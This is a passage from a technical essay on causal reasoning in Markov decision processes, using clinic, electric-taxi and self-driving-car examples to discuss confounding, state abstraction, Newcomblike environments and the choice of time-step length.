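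With a prescription, 80% of patients take the pill and 67% recover. Suppose a reminder app would raise the share who take the pill to 95%. If the app works equally well for severe and mild patients, the recovery rate would be 0.95 · 0.70 + 0.05 · 0.55 = 69%. The clinic can calculate this without trying the app. It also knows that no app of this kind can raise the rate above 70%, even if every patient takes the pill, so there is little point in paying for a better one. An MDP whose only actions are "prescribe" and "don't prescribe" can't express either conclusion.

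Pearl also explains how to test such claims indirectly. The clinic could randomise prescriptions and check whether the recovery rates match the 67% and 58% that the front-door method predicts. A mismatch would refute the model behind the estimates for taking the pill.

An intervention on cholesterol is harder to define than one on pill-taking because a diet and a drug may lower cholesterol equally but have different side effects. Pearl defines the intervention as an ideal one with no side effects, and attributes any larger benefit of a real treatment to its side effects. This definition is clear, but there may never be a treatment that fits it. An MDP avoids the problem by requiring the modeller to name the action, such as a particular drug at a particular dose. This makes the MDP better for choosing among existing treatments, though the causal diagram is more useful for deciding which new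 treatments to develop.

Someone also has to decide which variables to include and how finely to divide them. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) look for groups of states that a planner can safely merge. Their running example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without draining its battery. The problem has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 and about ten million on a 100 × 100.

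The method first works out which states are good or bad for a chosen goal, such as avoiding an empty battery. It then looks for minimal sets of facts that guarantee a state is in one of these groups. For example, a battery level of 1 and a position in the column farthest from the charger might be enough to guarantee that the taxi can't reach the charger, whatever its row and whether or not it has a passenger. The method treats these sets of facts as "causes" and merges states with the same causes into one abstract state. On many test problems, the resulting smaller models produced nearly optimal policies for the original models, and causes found in small versions of a problem often carried over to larger versions.

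Schmidt and colleagues use "cause" to mean a minimal sufficient condition within a known MDP, not the effect of setting a variable. Their method can't correct for confounding in recorded data. It also has to analyse the whole MDP before shrinking it, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

Merging states can also hide a confounder that the original model included. Suppose someone has a correct model of the one-visit clinic and merges "severe" and "mild" into a single state called "patient", which removes severity from the model. To get one recovery rate for each treatment, they have to average over the two kinds of patient. Weighting them by their shares among those who received each treatment gives the misleading rates from the records, while weighting them by their shares of the whole clinic gives the true ones.

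Schmidt and colleagues compare averaging with two alternatives. The first keeps the full range of probabilities, here 0.5 to 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 to 0.8 without it. The second treats planning as a game in which an opponent chooses the original state. The opponent would always choose "severe", so the planner would compare 0.5 with 0.3 and correctly give the drug. The game version performed best overall in their experiments.

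### When the environment responds to the policy

Replacing the old decision-maker's function with a new policy is supposed to leave the rest of the environment unchanged, but this can fail if other people know the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car chose between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, careful driving would probably look better. But once people learn that a type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it more often.

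They call such a model a Newcomblike decision process, after Newcomb's problem. In that problem, someone can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if they expected the person to take that box alone. Taking the transparent box as well always adds $1,000, but anyone the predictor expected to take both finds the opaque box empty.

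Their version of the problem works equally well as a driving example. A car either holds its place or gives way. Let p be the probability with which its policy holds its place, and suppose that other drivers leave it room with the same probability p. Holding its place then earns 10 if they leave room and 0 otherwise, while giving way earns 15 or 5. The average rewards are:

| Policy | Reward for holding its place | Reward for giving way | Value of the policy |
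|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold (p = 1) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half and half (p = 0.5) | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Always give way (p = 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In general, the policy's value is p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, so always holding is the best policy. But in every row, giving way has a reward 5 higher than holding. A learner that estimates the reward of each action and shifts towards the better one will end up always giving way, which is the worst policy.

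Confounding doesn't cause this failure. With the policy fixed at an even chance of each action, the car's daily choice is random and other drivers can't predict it, so 5 and 10 are the true effects of the two actions under that policy. Schulte and Poupart's result still holds for these data, but the learner can't use it to predict how those effects will change when the policy changes.

Confounding appears when the learner pools data from different policies. Suppose the car holds its place 90% of the time in one month and 10% of the time in the next. Holding earned 9 on average in the first month and 1 in the second, while giving way earned 14 and 6. Most of the holding happened in the first month, so the pooled averages are 8.2 for holding and 6.8 for giving way. An analyst who noticed that the policy was a common cause of the action and the reward would compare the actions within each month,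 and would correctly find that giving way was better by 5. But the car earned more overall in the month when it mostly held its place (9.5 on average, against 5.5), so the correction leads the analyst away from the better policy, which the pooled averages happened to favour.

The solution is to intervene on the policy itself. A causal diagram can include an arrow from the policy to other drivers' expectations, and another from those expectations to the reward. An experiment that ran each policy long enough for other drivers to adapt would then find values of 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that assign values to whole policies converge to the best one they consider. However, there are many more policies than actions, and each test may take months.

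Bell and colleagues prove that an ordinary value-based learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually stops choosing actions with lower estimated values. In the car example, the only ratifiable policy is always to give way.

A ratifiable policy can also be optimal. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts your policy and goes to the city where you are more likely to be. Tossing a coin between the two cities is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value, and otherwise explores, cannot converge to this policy. However, in simulations of a less symmetric version, a learner that shifted gradually from random choice towards the better action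 reliably found the best mixture.

Some learners never settle on a strategy. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always chose each action with the same probability as the agent, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In five runs, the agents kept switching between actions, and each cycle took longer than the last.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value over a set of possible environments. The agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but so far the method covers only problems without states. In the car example, comparing whole policies would be enough, and the worst-case rule would matter only if the agent were unsure how other drivers would respond.

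Bell and colleagues expect that in most real problems, only part of the environment responds to the agent's policy itself, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond only to its actions. Similarly, a drug works the same way whatever policy a clinic's program uses to prescribe it. But if patients learn that the program prescribes according to the pain they report, they may start to report pain differently.

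### Time steps, feedback and lasting causes

An MDP divides time into steps, and the step length can decide whether the data are confounded, as the dispute over the sepsis policy's four-hour steps suggests. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal on the hour and, half the time, falls within the next 30 minutes. A nurse gives a drug whenever it falls, and the drug always restores it by the next hour. Without the drug, it would stay low. Hourly records show normal pressure whether or not the nurse gave the drug, so the drug appears to do nothing. But if the nurse stopped giving it, half of the readings would be low.

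Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls, a nurse gives a drug in response, and the pressure returns to normal, all within an hour. Half-hourly records would include the fall, but hourly records miss it, so it becomes a hidden confounder. The hourly step also hides a feedback loop, because blood pressure affects whether the patient gets the drug and the drug affects blood pressure. A diagram with one variable for each over the whole hour would need arrows in both directions, but the causal diagrams used here don't allow loops. Shorter steps replace the loop with a chain from low pressure to the drug to normal pressure.

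The steps can also be too short. If a drug takes an hour to work and each step lasts five minutes, the next state depends on the last 12 actions. With two choices at each step, the state would have to distinguish 4,096 treatment histories, unless it included something like the amount of drug in the blood. Shorter steps also mean more decisions, which makes importance weights more extreme. A modeller needs a step short enough to separate causes from effects but long enough to keep the state manageable, and sometimes no such step exists.

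Hidden causes that persist over time, like the players' health in Schulte and Poupart's hockey example, usually break the Markov property, whereas those that the environment redraws at every step usually do not.

Suppose each patient at the clinic is permanently severe or mild, nobody records which, and every month is either good or bad. The chances of a good month are the same as the earlier recovery rates. Among patients on the drug this month, those who also took it last month have a good month 50% of the time, because nearly all of them are severe. Those who didn't take it last month have a good month 70% of the time. Last month's treatment therefore helps predict this month's outcome without affecting it. If severity changed at random every month, both groups would have a good month 54% of the time.

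A lasting hidden cause is also easier to correct for. If physicians gave a patient the drug in nine of the last ten months, the odds that the patient is severe are about 43 million to one. An analyst can therefore remove nearly all of the confounding from later visits, though not from early ones, by adding enough history to the state. Adding history does not help if the hidden cause changes every month.

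A program that takes over the prescribing can keep using the physicians' old decisions as evidence about their existing patients. For a new patient, it can judge severity only from outcomes, because its own prescriptions provide no evidence about severity. One bad month on the drug raises the probability that the patient's case is severe from 50% to 83%.
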